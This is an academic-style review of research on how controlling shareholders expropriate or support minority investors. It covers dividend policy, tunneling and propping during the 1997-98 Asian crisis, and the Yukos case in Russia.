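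One of the adjusted results does fit the reputation theory. Novo Mercado companies were significantly less inclined to pay dividends than private companies with an ordinary listing, perhaps because they had already reassured investors by accepting stricter rules. But Brazil is an awkward place to test voluntary dividends because its law required companies to pay dividends. La Porta and colleagues left out Brazil and four other countries for that reason.

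Bena and Hanousek's *Rent Extraction by Large Shareholders*, however, found that Czech companies with a majority owner aimed to pay out a low share of their profits, and concluded that these owners were expropriating the minority. *Dividend Policy with Controlling Shareholders* (2015) reviews earlier studies and finds overwhelming evidence that companies with controllers pay out less than others. A controller that never intends to sell shares has no use for a reputation among investors, so most controllers may pay out little even if the few that intend to sell pay out a lot.

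Byrne and O'Connor (2017) found a pattern across countries that is consistent with both theories. Payouts were high where companies had to disclose a lot, because investors could see the profits and demand a share, and where companies disclosed very little, because growing companies used dividends to build a reputation. Payouts were lowest where disclosure was moderate. This is probably the best reconciliation available, although it does not prove that controllers had the motives proposed in the theory. None of these studies observed a controller changing its dividends after changing its plans to sell shares.

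### Can a controller be held to its dividend?

Once a dividend is paid, the controller can no longer take that money, but the payment does not commit the company to another dividend next year. As in Gomes's model, a controller that is about to sell shares may keep paying dividends to protect the share price, but it loses this reason after its last sale. It also owns a smaller stake by then, so it gains more than before from stopping the dividend and taking the money.

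Companies that pay dividends usually keep paying them. In an average year, 86% of the dividend-paying companies in Fernandes's Brazilian sample paid again the next year, 8% stopped, and the rest left the sample. This may be because stopping has bad consequences, or only because most companies had no reason to stop.

A controller may also pay dividends because it needs the cash. French controllers have tax reasons to borrow through the holding companies at the top of their pyramids, which then need cash to service the debt. *Blockholders and Leverage* found that dividends rose in proportion to this borrowing, and that companies whose controllers had borrowed this way invested significantly less. Minority investors got their share of the dividends but lost whatever the company would have earned by investing the money.

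This is another possible explanation for the high dividends that Faccio and colleagues found in tightly controlled European groups. The groups' controllers may have been moving money up the pyramid to pay their own debts, regardless of what investors demanded.

Some researchers treat dividends in China as a form of tunneling. *Dividend tunneling and joint expropriation* found that, from 2004 to 2008, companies listed in Shanghai paid lower cash dividends when other large shareholders could counterbalance the controller. If dividends mainly protected the minority, these shareholders would probably have pushed for higher ones. Before the reform that began in 2005, many Chinese controllers could not sell their shares on the exchange, so dividends were probably one of their few legal ways to get cash out.

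Even when investors force a controller to pay a dividend, the controller may not expropriate less. In *Shareholder Protection and Agency Costs*, a laboratory experiment published in 2017, stronger legal protection made insiders pay out five times as large a share in dividends. This supports the outcome model more directly than a comparison of countries can. But the insiders also expropriated at twice the rate, and outsiders invested 45% less.

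## How did minority investors fare in the Asian crisis of 1997-98?

The Asian financial crisis offers a cleaner test of why controllers hold back than governance scores or dividends, which are weak evidence because they differ between companies for many reasons. The crisis damaged the prospects of many companies at about the same time, while most of their owners stayed the same. It began on 2 July 1997, when Thailand devalued the baht. Wang and Albuquerque's *Investor Protection and Exchange Rates* describes dramatic devaluations, collapsing share prices and falling output in several East Asian countries, followed by trouble in Latin America later that year and in Brazil and Russia in 1998. Joh's *The Korean Economic Crisis and Corporate Governance System* (2004) recounts that foreign banks, which had usually renewed their short-term loans to Korean financial institutions each year, now demanded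 repayment. Total lending in Korea fell by 11% during 1998, and the share of loans more than six months overdue rose from 6.7% to 10.5%.

In the one-period model, a controller takes more when money left in the company earns less. How much this adds to investors' losses depends on k, the ease of taking. Suppose that a company has 100, its controller has a 30% stake, and the crisis cuts the return on investment by a third, from 1.2 to 0.8:

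| Ease of taking (k) | Taken before the crisis | Taken in the crisis | Fall in what is left for all shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 34% |
| 40 | 25.6 | 30.4 | 38% |
| 80 | 51.2 | 60.8 | 46% |

If the controller took the same amount in both years, the shares would fall by exactly a third, however large that amount was. Investors already pay less for a company whose controller steals a lot, so its shares should fall further than its business only if investors expect the controller to steal more than before. The advantage of studying a crisis is that a company's permanent faults, such as a mediocre manager, are already reflected in the share price. They don't affect the comparison unless they do more damage in bad times.

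A severe shock might lead even some of Kang's stationary controllers to loot the company. A controller that had behaved well to please foreign lenders had less reason to do so once the lenders had left, unless it expected them back soon.

### Weak protection and falling currencies

Johnson and colleagues, who devised the one-period model, tested its prediction on the emerging markets open to foreign capital, all of which the crisis affected. They measured investor protection with data that La Porta and colleagues published in 1997 and 1998. They then compared the explanatory power of investor protection with that of the standard macroeconomic measures. Wang and Albuquerque list these measures as growth in broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits), foreign reserves, and the amount of imports those reserves could pay for.

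Johnson and colleagues found that corporate governance explained better than central bank reserves or money supply growth why currencies and share prices fell more in some countries than in others. Reserves and money supply growth are obvious candidates because a central bank with few dollars will struggle to defend its currency, and one that has let the money supply grow quickly may struggle too. The most informative measures, however, were those of how effectively a country protected minority shareholders.

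One possible reason shareholder protection predicts exchange rates is that foreigners who expect controllers to steal will sell their shares and exchange the proceeds for dollars, which pushes the currency down. Foreign investors then lose on both the share price and the currency. If a share falls by 40% in local money and the currency falls by 30% against the dollar, a foreign investor is left with 42 cents of each dollar.

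A fall in the local currency can also lower a company's share price, because it makes dollar debts harder to repay. This may happen even if the company's controller is honest. So the results for currencies and share prices are not two independent confirmations of the theory.

The comparison also rests on few countries. Friedman and colleagues treat the 23 emerging markets that CLSA covered in 2001 as the set of developing countries open to capital flows. In a sample of about that size, a few bad cases can make a large difference. It is also hard to separate the effect of weak shareholder protection from that of the problems that tend to accompany it. Claessens and Fan note that Asian companies often faced weak legal systems, poor law enforcement and corruption together, and any of these could frighten investors in a crisis. *Cronyism and capital controls* (Johnson and Mitton, 2002) summarises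 the earlier study as evidence that the crisis was more severe where institutions, particularly investor protection, were weaker.

Johnson and colleagues observed that currencies and shares fell further in some countries than in others. They inferred that controlling owners took more from minority investors, but offered this only as "a possible explanation".

### Companies that disclosed more

Comparing companies in the same country removes some of these difficulties, since they share a currency, a central bank and a legal system. Companies also differed enough to make the comparison useful. Hanazaki and Liu (2003), in *The Asian Crisis and Corporate Governance*, used data on companies in Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, and found that the differences between companies widened as their performance fell.

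Mitton (2002), in *A Cross-Firm Analysis of the Impact of Corporate Governance*, looked at the share prices of 398 companies in the same five countries. Shares did significantly better in companies with better disclosure, more concentrated outside ownership, or a single line of business.

Mitton's two indicators of good disclosure were American depositary receipts, which are certificates that let American investors trade a foreign company's shares, and an audit by one of the six largest international accounting firms. Both could make tunneling harder to hide, which would amount to a lower k in the model. Diversification could have the opposite effect, since a company in several industries has more internal dealings for outsiders to follow.

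Mitton concludes that companies have some power to prevent expropriation even where the law does not. Controlling owners usually decide whether their company hires a strict auditor or lists abroad. If these choices protect investors, owners who want outside capital can use them to limit their own ability to expropriate before a crisis. But owners who never meant to expropriate would give up little by doing the same, so the better returns may reflect the kind of owner who makes such choices.

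Debt also complicates the comparison. In a separate sample of Asian companies from before the crisis, Friedman and colleagues found that listing on a major American exchange was associated with a debt ratio 8 percentage points lower, and using one of the six large auditors with a ratio 3.4 points lower. Companies with less debt were less vulnerable when credit became scarce. A study therefore has to separate the benefit of being open with investors from the benefit of owing less money.

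Other research supports the finding on outside ownership. Claessens and Fan describe a study by Lins of 1,433 companies in 18 emerging markets, half of them in Asia. Companies were worth more when they had large shareholders outside management, especially in countries with weak shareholder protection. A shareholder with 15% of a company has far more reason to watch the controller than one with a few hundred shares.

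Large shareholders can side with the controller, as Faccio and colleagues suspected they did in Asia. But Mitton's result suggests that outside owners were useful on balance during the crisis, though they may also have chosen to invest in sounder companies.

Claessens and Fan are less hopeful. They accept that companies can reduce investors' fears by, for example, hiring reputable auditors, but they think the crisis showed that such measures can achieve little when a country's institutions are weak. The two views are compatible, because a good auditor may have saved investors part of their money even in a year when they lost most of it.

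### Companies whose controllers had more votes than profits

In *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Lemmon and Lins (2003) tested the theory more directly. They examined whether investors in 800 companies across eight East Asian countries lost more when the people in charge had a much larger share of the votes than of the profits.

During the crisis, shares in the exposed companies returned 10 to 20 percentage points less than other shares. That is a large difference when all shares are falling. If other shares lost 60% of their value, for example, their investors would have 40 left out of every 100, while investors in the exposed companies would have only 20 to 30, a quarter to a half less.

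An earlier version of the study, *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, And Firm Value*, gives slightly different estimates. Tobin's q fell by 12% more in the companies where minority investors were most exposed to expropriation, and those companies' shares did worse by about 9% a year. Both estimates account for differences between countries and industries, for risk, and for the strength of each country's legal institutions.

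In the same version, companies with a gap between votes and profits showed no different change in performance from other companies before the crisis. If they had been in long-term decline, it should have shown up then. Their shares may already have been cheaper, as Claessens and colleagues found for 1996, but the discount seems to have grown only when prospects worsened.

The one-period model does not by itself explain the pattern that Lemmon and Lins found. With k at 40, the same crisis reduces what is left for shareholders by 40% if the controller has a 50% stake, and by 36% if it has a 20% stake. The controller with the larger stake was holding back more in good times, so the crisis can increase its taking by more. To get the observed pattern, we have to assume that a pyramid also makes taking easier, perhaps because it gives the controller more companies to trade with. If this raises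 k to 80 for the controller with the 20% stake, the fall is 44%.

The extra losses may also reflect the choice between looting and staying. Controllers with small stakes get little of the company's future dividends, so unless skimming makes up for this, they have less reason to stay, and a smaller shock may be enough to make them loot. Under either explanation, the extra losses are poor evidence that a bigger stake by itself protects investors in a crisis.

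### Korea's family groups

Korea had a severe crisis and an unusual number of large family-controlled business groups, called chaebol, which had borrowed heavily. Joh reports that the average Korean company in 1997 had debts of 396% of its equity, compared with 193% in Japan and 154% in the United States. The figure for the 30 largest groups was 519%, and 18 of them lost money that year.

Six of Korea's 30 largest business groups defaulted in 1997, with combined debts of 24 trillion won, or 5.3% of national income. Joh argues that they failed before the other Asian economies collapsed, because their profits were too low to service their loans. The dates in Joh's chapter support this timing only for Hanbo, Sammi and Jinro, which defaulted between January and April. Kia defaulted two weeks after the baht fell, and Haitai and New-Core defaulted in November. Still, Korean share prices had been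 declining since late 1994, so investors may have priced in some of the trouble before the crisis began. If they had, the price falls during the crisis would understate what bad governance cost them.

*Corporate governance and firm value* (Baek, Kang and Park, 2004) reports that companies lost less of their share value when foreign investors with no ties to the company held large stakes. Companies with better disclosure also lost less, as in Mitton's study, and so did those with alternative sources of outside finance. Chaebol companies with concentrated ownership were not protected from larger losses.

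During the crisis, share prices fell less at Korean companies in which foreigners held larger stakes, even though foreigners were selling Korean shares. Foreign owners may have supervised controllers, or they may have been good at picking companies that did not need supervision. The price falls alone are not enough to show which explanation is right.

Access to finance also has two interpretations. A controller that can still raise money has a reason to treat investors decently, which would fit the theory that needing outside capital restrains controllers. But a company that can borrow elsewhere will also survive a credit squeeze more easily, whoever controls it.

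The chaebol result fits poorly with the idea that a larger stake restrains a controller. But Joh had found the expected pattern in 4,702 annual observations of listed Korean companies between 1993 and 1997. Profits were higher by about 0.5% of sales when the controlling family's stake was 10 percentage points larger, and lower by about 0.2% of sales when the gap between control and ownership was 10 points wider. Companies in the 70 largest groups had profits lower by about 1.3% to 1.6% of sales, even after allowing for the family's stake or the gap.

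One way to reconcile these findings is that a controlling family considers its group as a whole. It may own a large stake in a healthy company and still use that company's money to rescue a weaker one in which it has more to lose, such as a private firm it owns outright. The larger that stake, the more the rescue costs the family, but a crisis makes the rescue more urgent.

### Did controllers take more?

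All of these share price studies measure what investors were willing to pay. If investors feared that a controller would loot the company, they would sell, and the price would fall even if the controller took nothing. If a controller hid its tunneling well, the price might not fall until much later. To show that controllers took more, one would have to trace the money they took out of their companies.

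Joh concludes from company accounts that controlling shareholders in Korea diverted resources. In this study, the larger of the Korean ones that Claessens and Fan describe, profits were lower in companies that invested more in other members of their own group, and higher in those that invested more in unrelated companies. The link between investing within the group and low profits was stronger for listed companies, which have more outside shareholders to bear the cost. The accounts fit Joh's conclusion, but they would look similar if controlling families had sincerely overrated their own businesses.

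Loan guarantees are a better documented channel. On average, a few large, successful companies in a chaebol guaranteed about 80% of the group's debt, which allowed even badly run affiliates to borrow. Guarantees by the 30 largest groups equaled 470% of their equity in 1993. By 1997 they had fallen to 92%, still enough to wipe out most of the groups' equity if every guarantee had come due.

A guarantee can transfer wealth without any new decision by the controller. Suppose a healthy company in which the family owns 20% has guaranteed a loan of 100 to a weak affiliate, and the lender would recover nothing from the affiliate in a default. If the chance of default is 10%, the guarantee costs the healthy company 10 on average, of which outside shareholders bear 8. If a crisis raises the chance to 50%, their share of the cost rises to 40. The healthy company's shares would fall sharply, as the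 theory predicts, even though the family had taken nothing more since the crisis began. The family's control would still have hurt investors, but through a decision the family made years earlier.

Johnson and Mitton studied 424 Malaysian companies and identified those whose officers or main shareholders were close to leading politicians. These connected companies lost about $60 billion of market value between July 1997 and August 1998. Johnson and Mitton attribute about 9% of this, or $5.4 billion, to a fall in the value of the favours that investors expected the companies to receive from the government. A researcher who knew only that companies with well-connected owners had lost more might have attributed this loss to theft by the owners.

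The most direct reports of looting come from Russia after its devaluation in August 1998. Friedman and colleagues, citing the brokerage Troika Dialog, write that most of the banks and companies that collapsed there were completely looted. Their creditors and minority shareholders got nothing. A total loss does not prove theft in any single case, since the devaluation alone could have ruined a bank that owed dollars, but it shows how little investors could recover through the law. Creditors in Thailand also reportedly received very little, after bankruptcies that typically took up to ten years.

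Controllers also moved money into troubled companies, sometimes using their own funds. Friedman and colleagues describe how the Salim group, which had businesses in several Asian countries, moved funds from a listed company in Hong Kong to a listed one in Indonesia. This helped the Indonesian company's minority investors, but unless the Hong Kong company got something of equal value in return, its own minority investors paid for part of the rescue.

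## What caused the Asian losses?

In the one-period model, a crisis makes controllers take more, so the model cannot explain why some of them put their own money into failing companies. The losses also have more than one possible explanation. Controllers may have taken more, either because money left in the company earned less, as in the model, or because foreign lenders had left, which may have made a good record less valuable. Or controllers may have taken no more than before, and the companies with badly protected investors were more fragile, with heavy debts, confusing accounts or political favours that the government could no longer afford.

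All three explanations predict that badly governed companies would lose more of their market value. They differ about what controllers did and about which companies should have suffered most:

| Explanation | Transfers to controllers | Companies that should lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Lower returns | Rise | Those whose projects suffered most |
| Less valuable access to capital | Rise | Those that had expected to raise money and no longer could |
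| Fragility | Do not rise | Those with the most debt, the least clear accounts or the most valuable favours |

To separate the effect of lower returns from that of lost access to capital, a researcher would have to compare companies whose projects had suffered equally but whose chances of raising money differed. This is hard to do for 1997 because the crisis damaged both projects and access to capital at once. A good record may even have become more valuable, since capital was scarce and a controller that expected lenders to return may have had more reason to keep their trust.

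More than one explanation can be right. Pajuste studied the returns of 417 listed companies in transition economies during the Russian crisis of 1998. Returns were lower for companies that had more debt, exported to Russia or competed with Russian imports, as one would expect even without expropriation. But they were also lower in countries where the law protected shareholders poorly, and for companies without a large foreign shareholder.

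### Why rescue a failing company?

Economists call it propping when a controller uses private wealth to support a company with minority investors. Friedman and colleagues collected several cases from the Asian crisis. In the summer of 1999, Lee Kun Hee, the head of the family that controlled the Samsung group, gave up part of his personal fortune to pay the debts of Samsung Motors, a carmaker close to bankruptcy. The CP group of Thailand sold businesses in Thailand and China, including a brewery and a supermarket chain, apparently to raise cash for its companies on the Thai stock exchange. The Salim group sold private assets in the Netherlands to rescue listed companies in Indonesia and the Philippines.

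Creditors in many of these countries had little hope of seizing a defaulter's property, so they could not easily force a controller to pay. Friedman and colleagues argue that controllers paid to keep the company in business. If a company defaults and closes, the controller loses their share of future profits and the chance to take money from it later.

They extend the one-period model to many years and add a fixed debt payment due every year. Suppose, as before, that a company has 100, its controller owns 30%, and the ease of taking, k, is 40. The company now owes creditors 60 at the end of the year. If it cannot pay, it closes, and the controller loses future income from it worth 50 today.

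With a return of 0.8, the controller would like to take 30.4 of the company's 100, but the remaining 69.6 would shrink to 55.7, less than the 60 owed to creditors. The company has to invest 75 to end up with 60, so the controller can take only 25 if it wants to keep the company open. With a return of 0.5, the company has to invest 120, so the controller must add 20 of its own. The model assumes that moving money in costs as much as moving it out, which brings the total cost of the rescue to 25. The rescue preserves a future worth 50, so the controller gains 25, compared with the 20 it would have earned from looting after costs.

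| Return (R) | Controller takes if the company has no debt | Controller takes if the company owes 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.8 | 30.4 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 34 | −20 (it pays in) |
| 0.4 | 35.2 | 40 |

With a return of 0.4, the controller would have to put in 50 and pay another 31 to transfer that money, far more than the company's future is worth. The controller therefore takes 40 and then lets the company fail. This is more than it would have taken from a company without debt, because it no longer has any interest in what is left.

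Friedman and colleagues conclude that debt can reassure investors even where creditors cannot seize anything, because it gives the controller a reason to rescue the company after a moderate shock. But debt also raises the risk of looting after a severe shock. They suggest that this may be why countries with weak institutions sometimes grow quickly on borrowed money and then suffer severe crises. Shareholders benefit from a rescue only indirectly, because the controller's money goes to the creditors. The shareholders get nothing that year but still own part of a company that is still operating.

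The model can also separate the effect of lower returns from that of a less valuable future. Suppose the return is 0.6, so that the company needs all of its 100 to pay its debt. A controller with a future worth 50 takes nothing. If lenders have left for good and that future is worth only 10, the controller takes 40, although the company's projects are no worse. This happens only because the company has debt it can default on. Without debt, the company in the model never fails, however much the controller takes, so the value of the future doesn't affect the amount taken.

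### Did investors expect rescues?

If debt reassures investors in this way, companies with worse governance should borrow more. Friedman and colleagues compared debt ratios with CLSA's governance scores for 356 non-financial companies in emerging markets in 2001. Companies that scored ten points higher had debt ratios 2.3 percentage points lower on average, after controlling for size, profitability, growth, industry and country. The scores they used left out CLSA's credit for limiting debt, which would have produced this result automatically.

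A simpler explanation for this pattern is that a company with a bad reputation among shareholders has to borrow because nobody will buy its shares. Most of the result also came from Asian companies, and a separate comparison found a much weaker link between governance and debt in western Europe. Friedman and colleagues say they are not confident that their method identifies cause and effect.

Their other test used share prices from the crisis. They assumed that a controller who can easily move money out of a company can just as easily move money in, and that both are easier in a pyramid. If so, investors should have worried less about a pyramid company's debt, because they could expect the controller to rescue the company. The sample was 305 non-financial companies in the five worst-hit countries. Between July 1997 and August 1998, a debt ratio 10 percentage points higher went with a share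 return 4.4 points lower for companies outside pyramids, but only 1.9 points lower for those in pyramids.

This fits the theory, but the prices do not show that any controller paid for a rescue. Investors may have expected the money to come from other companies in the group, as it did in the Salim group's Hong Kong transfer. Shares in pyramid companies with no debt, whose investors had no rescue to hope for, did worse than shares in similar companies outside pyramids. Friedman and colleagues ask for direct evidence on the size of such transfers, which is hard to find because shareholders who benefit from a secret rescue have no reason to complain.

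They also write, in passing, that the crisis was intense but short and that relatively few Asian companies collapsed or were looted outright. If so, outright looting cannot account for most of the losses.

### Shares that fell further and recovered further

A controlling owner who loots a company leaves little to recover, but one who only takes more in bad years should take less when conditions improve. In *Do controlling shareholders' expropriation incentives imply a link between corporate governance and firm value?*, Bae, Baek and colleagues (2012) modeled how incentives to expropriate change during a crisis and the recovery, and tested the model on Asian companies. Those with weaker governance lost more of their share value during the crisis and regained more of it afterward.

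The rebound makes it unlikely that these companies were just in permanent decline, or that their controllers had emptied most of them. It fits a temporary rise in expropriation, or a temporary fear of it, but a company where nobody steals could rebound the same way.

In the earlier example, a crisis cuts the return from 1.2 to 0.8. Suppose the return later goes back to 1.2. If the company has no debt and k is 80, the amount left for shareholders falls by 46% and then rises by 87%. If k is 10, it falls by 34% and then rises by 52%. The company with a k of 80, which is easier to steal from, therefore has both the larger fall and the larger rebound. But debt can produce the same pattern without any theft. If a third company has 100 to invest and owes 34, and its controller takes nothing, its shareholders have 86 left in a good year and 46 in the crisis, so their shares fall and recover by almost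 exactly the same percentages as those of the company with a k of 80.

A researcher can adjust for debt and for how strongly each share usually moves with the market, then check whether the shares of badly governed companies still move more. But if controllers always take more in bad years, their companies' shares will always move more strongly with the market, and the market adjustment will make the effect of governance look too small.

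Malaysian politics provided a better test. Johnson and Mitton had found that politically connected companies lost more in the first phase of the crisis, and they followed the same companies into September 1998. That month, the government restricted the movement of money across the country's borders, and Prime Minister Mahathir fired his deputy, Anwar, who was later jailed. Until then, it had made little difference which man a company was linked to. Among non-financial companies, those linked to Mahathir had returned 7.9 percentage points less than unconnected ones since July 1997, and those linked to Anwar had returned 5.9 points less.

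In September, companies linked to Mahathir returned 19.9 percentage points more than unconnected ones, while those linked to Anwar returned 6.3 points less. If connected companies merely followed the market more closely, both groups should have done well when it recovered. Johnson and Mitton attribute about $1.6 billion (32%) of the $5 billion that Mahathir-linked companies gained that month to an increase in the value of their connections.

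Anwar's group had only 14 companies, but it is unlikely that they were simply worse businesses. Most of the connections came from chance friendships, including one Anwar made at school, and often began before the businessman became involved with the company. Before the crisis, investors also did not seem to expect more theft from politically connected controllers, since the ratio of book value to share price was similar in connected and unconnected companies.

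Shares in Malaysian companies linked to Mahathir fell more than other shares and then recovered more, as shares in badly governed companies did across Asia. Political favours can therefore produce this pattern even if controllers take no more from their shareholders than before. In the first phase of the crisis, a political connection was associated with about the same loss as a debt ratio 55 percentage points higher.

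The restrictions on capital might also have weakened controlling owners' restraint by making it harder for companies to raise money abroad. Among financial companies linked to Mahathir, those that had used foreign markets beat unconnected companies by 22.1 points in September, while those that had not beat them by 54.2 points. Among non-financial companies, the leads were much closer, at 12.2 and 13.5 points. Johnson and Mitton suggest that companies with access to foreign money gained less because they had lost some of it. The same difference would have appeared if investors expected controlling owners to behave worse without foreign lenders. Johnson and Mitton do not consider the evidence especially strong.

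### Which assets do investors distrust?

A company's balance sheet can also help separate a fear of theft from general weakness. Because cash is easier to steal than a factory, a growing fear of theft should reduce what investors will pay for a company's cash more than for its factories. In a slump, by contrast, factories, unsold goods and customers' unpaid bills should lose value even if the controller is honest.

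Cheung, Rau and colleagues (2021), in *Does the market understand the ex ante risk of expropriation by controlling shareholders?*, studied pairs of listed Chinese companies and their unlisted parents. When the risk of tunneling rose, investors applied a larger discount to the listed company's cash and to money the controller owed it, but not to its inventories, factories or customers' unpaid bills.

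This is good evidence that investors recognise the risk of theft and adjust their valuations as it changes. It makes it more plausible that fear of controllers contributed to the Asian losses, but does not show how much.

### Following the money

Chinese companies must report many of their dealings with their controlling owners, so researchers can trace some transfers directly. In *Tunneling and propping up*, Cheung, Jing and colleagues (2009) examined such deals from 2001 and 2002. Minority investors sometimes lost from them (tunneling) and sometimes gained (propping), with more tunneling than propping on balance.

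Guo and Ma (2009), in *Related lending*, looked at loans between Chinese companies and their controllers. A loan to the controller can be a form of tunneling, because the controller may pay too little interest or never repay, while a loan from the controller can keep a weak company open. Controllers diverted less when the company had better investment opportunities, as the theory of lower returns predicts. Companies in financial distress either lent more to their controllers or received more from them, which resembles the choice between looting and propping in the multi-year model. (Some of the distressed companies may have been in distress because their controllers had already taken so much.)

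These studies compare companies in China, which was not having a financial crisis of its own at the time. The best evidence from a recession comes from Chile. *How Do Internal Capital Markets Work?* (Buchuk, Larrain and colleagues, 2019) uses hand-collected data on loans between companies in Chilean business groups from 2001 to 2013. The groups had formed long before the recession of 2008-09, which came from abroad and surprised most people.

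Lending within the groups rose quickly during the recession. The money went mainly to companies with a high Tobin's q and little cash of their own. If controllers had been tunneling, it should have moved up the pyramids, toward companies in which they had larger cash-flow stakes. The companies through which the controllers held the rest of the group both borrowed and lent more, so they were passing money along rather than accumulating it. The borrowers later did better than the lenders. Over the five years after the recession, the borrowers' return on assets was also 3.8% higher on average than that of similar companies outside any group.

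A researcher who saw only that dealings within these groups rose during a recession might have concluded that tunneling rose too. The same caution applies to Joh's study of Korea, in which Joh treated investment in other group members as a sign that controllers were diverting money. Almeida, Kim and Kim, cited by Buchuk and colleagues, found that Korean groups used internal transfers during the Asian crisis to keep investing in their fast-growing companies. Studies of Italian and Indian groups found that such transfers prevented bankruptcies, while studies of related lending in China and Mexico found tunneling.

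However, Chile is a poor place to look for looting because its laws may have left controllers little opportunity to steal. It tied with Hong Kong for the highest score for strength of law in Durnev and Kim's sample. The loans could also have hurt minority investors in the lending companies if the interest was too low for the risk, even though the money went to good projects.

A controller can also profit from a crisis without taking anything out of the company, by buying shares while they are cheap. Abudy and Lauterbach (2014), in *Changes in Controlling Shareholders' Holdings*, studied 75 large Israeli companies between 2000 and 2011 and found that controllers tended to increase their stakes when the market fell and reduce them when it rose. Investors who sold to them in a bad year missed the recovery. But a larger stake gives the controller more reason not to expropriate the remaining investors,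 so those who stayed may have benefited.

The economist Philippon argues that tunneling should decline in bad times because investors become less willing to tolerate it. The Chinese loans suggest the opposite, and are the best direct evidence that controllers take more when a company has poor opportunities. There is no comparable evidence that they take more when future financing stops mattering. Russian controllers looted banks and companies after the 1998 devaluation, when they were unlikely to be able to borrow again, but their businesses had also lost much of their value, which alone may explain the looting.

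Some later writers are more confident. In a report for the International Monetary Fund, Elekdag, Alter and colleagues (2016) cite Johnson and colleagues' original study of the crisis for the argument that weak governance went with "significantly more expropriation of cash and tangible assets by managers". But Johnson and colleagues had offered this only as a possibility.

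## Why did Yukos turn from stripping assets to courting investors?

Most of the evidence so far compares different companies, whose controllers may differ in honesty or patience. At the Russian oil company Yukos, the same people first took wealth from minority investors and then, within about two years, began to court them. Russian courts remained weak throughout, so they probably don't explain the change.

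Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) argue in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* that rapid mass privatisation leads to massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders unless a country is already equipped to prevent it. They had supported rapid privatisation themselves, but later concluded that the way Russia sold its companies had made the self-dealing worse.

The sale of Yukos was part of a scheme called loans for shares, in which a few well-connected businessmen lent the government money against stakes in large companies. *Russian evolution* (Lanchner, 2002), a magazine profile, describes how the banker Mikhail Khodorkovsky won 78% of Yukos in December 1995 for $309 million. Formally, $159 million of this was a loan. When the government failed to repay it, Khodorkovsky was supposed to sell the shares and split any profit with the state. He sold them to his own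 shell company for $1.1 million more than the loan.

### Cheap oil and new shares

Yukos owned only part of its main oil producers, and outside investors held the rest. Critics said these producers sold oil to offshore companies far below the market price and therefore kept reporting losses. Analysts estimated that this cost the producers hundreds of millions of dollars before 2000. Khodorkovsky denied it and blamed inefficient equipment for the losses.

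This kind of tunneling also makes it cheaper to buy out the minority. Suppose Yukos owned 51% of a producer that would earn 100 a year at market prices, and investors valued it at five times its profits. If below-market sales moved 80 of the profit elsewhere, minority investors would lose 39 a year. The producer's value would also fall from 500 to 100, so Yukos could buy the minority's shares for 49 instead of 245.

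Investors who refused to exchange their shares for Yukos stock also risked having their stakes diluted. In March 1999, Khodorkovsky used Yukos's votes to authorise huge share issues at three producers. The number of shares in one of them, Tomskneft, would have quadrupled, so an investor with 20% would have been left with 5%. Thirteen offshore companies were to buy the new shares with IOUs that other Yukos subsidiaries would not have to pay for four years.

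A Russian court barred representatives of the largest foreign investor, the American billionaire Kenneth Dart, from one of the shareholder meetings. Dmitry Vasiliev, who headed the securities commission, tried to investigate the share issues but had no power to make anyone cooperate. He resigned rather than approve the share issues.

Outside investors in Yukos itself also lost heavily. Three foreign banks had lent Khodorkovsky's bank $236 million against 30.5% of Yukos's shares. His bank defaulted after the Russian crisis of August 1998, and the lenders seized the shares. The share price had fallen from $6 in July 1997 to 10 cents by June 1999. The lenders sold at a loss, and Khodorkovsky bought back most of the stake, probably for less than half of what his bank had borrowed.

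Dart gave up in December 1999, selling his shares in the producers for a reported $120 million. According to The Moscow Times' *Dart, Yukos Resolve Long Running Feud*, that was more than the stock market value of all of Yukos a week earlier. Yukos could now take full ownership of its subsidiaries. It then cancelled the new share issues, which it no longer needed as a threat.

### Courting investors

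Khodorkovsky had begun preparing for the next stage a year earlier, in December 1998, when he asked the oil services company Schlumberger to send him senior managers. One of them, Michel Soublin, became Yukos's finance chief and introduced American-style accounts, a board made up mostly of outsiders, and a rule that new share issues needed a large majority of shareholders' votes.

Yousef-Martinek, Minder and Rabimov (2003), in *Yukos Oil*, point out that the voting rule meant little at first. It required just over 75% of the votes, and management still held more than that. Investors waited to see whether Yukos would keep its promises, and the share price rose only as it did:

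| Date | Events at Yukos | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | Dispute with minority investors | $0.10 |
| December 1999 | Settlement with Dart | $0.12 |
| End of 2000 | First governance reforms in place | $2 |
| September 2002 | Quarterly accounts, dividends, owners disclosed | $9.01 |
| Summer 2003 | Planned merger with a rival, Sibneft | about $10 |

Yukos approved its first dividend in June 2001. For 2001 it paid $506 million, or 14.6% of its profit, by Lanchner's figures. (Yousef-Martinek and colleagues give $400 million for the dividend paid in 2002.) In June 2002 Khodorkovsky revealed that he and five associates owned or controlled 61% of the company. On that basis, their share of the $506 million was about $309 million, the same amount they had paid for 78% of Yukos in 1995.

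Few large Russian companies had disclosed their owners. For *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, Guriev and Rachinsky had to work through more than 500 intermediate owners to find out who ultimately controlled the companies in their sample.

### Did Yukos need the money?

Soublin said Yukos needed actively traded shares to raise enough money, attract talented people and find foreign partners. Its plans included $4 billion for new Siberian oilfields and $2 billion for a pipeline to China. This fits the theory that controlling owners refrain from expropriating minority investors because they want outside capital.

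However, Yukos had needed money much more urgently when it was treating investors badly. Around 1999 it was nearly $3 billion in debt and had not paid its workers for six months. By 2001 it was earning $3.47 billion a year. It could have funded both Siberian projects with about two years of profits, even after paying dividends at the 2001 level.

The theory can partly account for this. After the 1998 crisis, foreign investors had little interest in Russian shares, however well a company behaved. The prospect of raising money may therefore have influenced Khodorkovsky more in 2000 than in 1999, even though Yukos needed the money less by then.

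The end of the buyouts explains the timing better. A low share price saved Khodorkovsky and his partners money while they were buying out other investors, but reduced their own wealth once they had finished. Yousef-Martinek and colleagues observe that Khodorkovsky moved toward transparency as soon as he had squeezed out the minority shareholders. He dated the decision to make Yukos a substantial public company from the consolidation of its subsidiaries in late 1999.

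The controllers also had less to gain from taking money out of the producers, because the producers no longer had minority investors of their own. Yukos itself still had them, so with a 61% stake, the controllers could have gained 39 cents at other shareholders' expense for every dollar they moved to a private company.

A plan to sell shares could have made the controlling owners give up that gain. Lanchner reports that they hoped to sell 5% to 10% of their stake, or 3% to 6% of the company, when Yukos listed in New York. The money would have gone to them, not to Yukos, as in Gomes's model of a controller who behaves well to get a good price.

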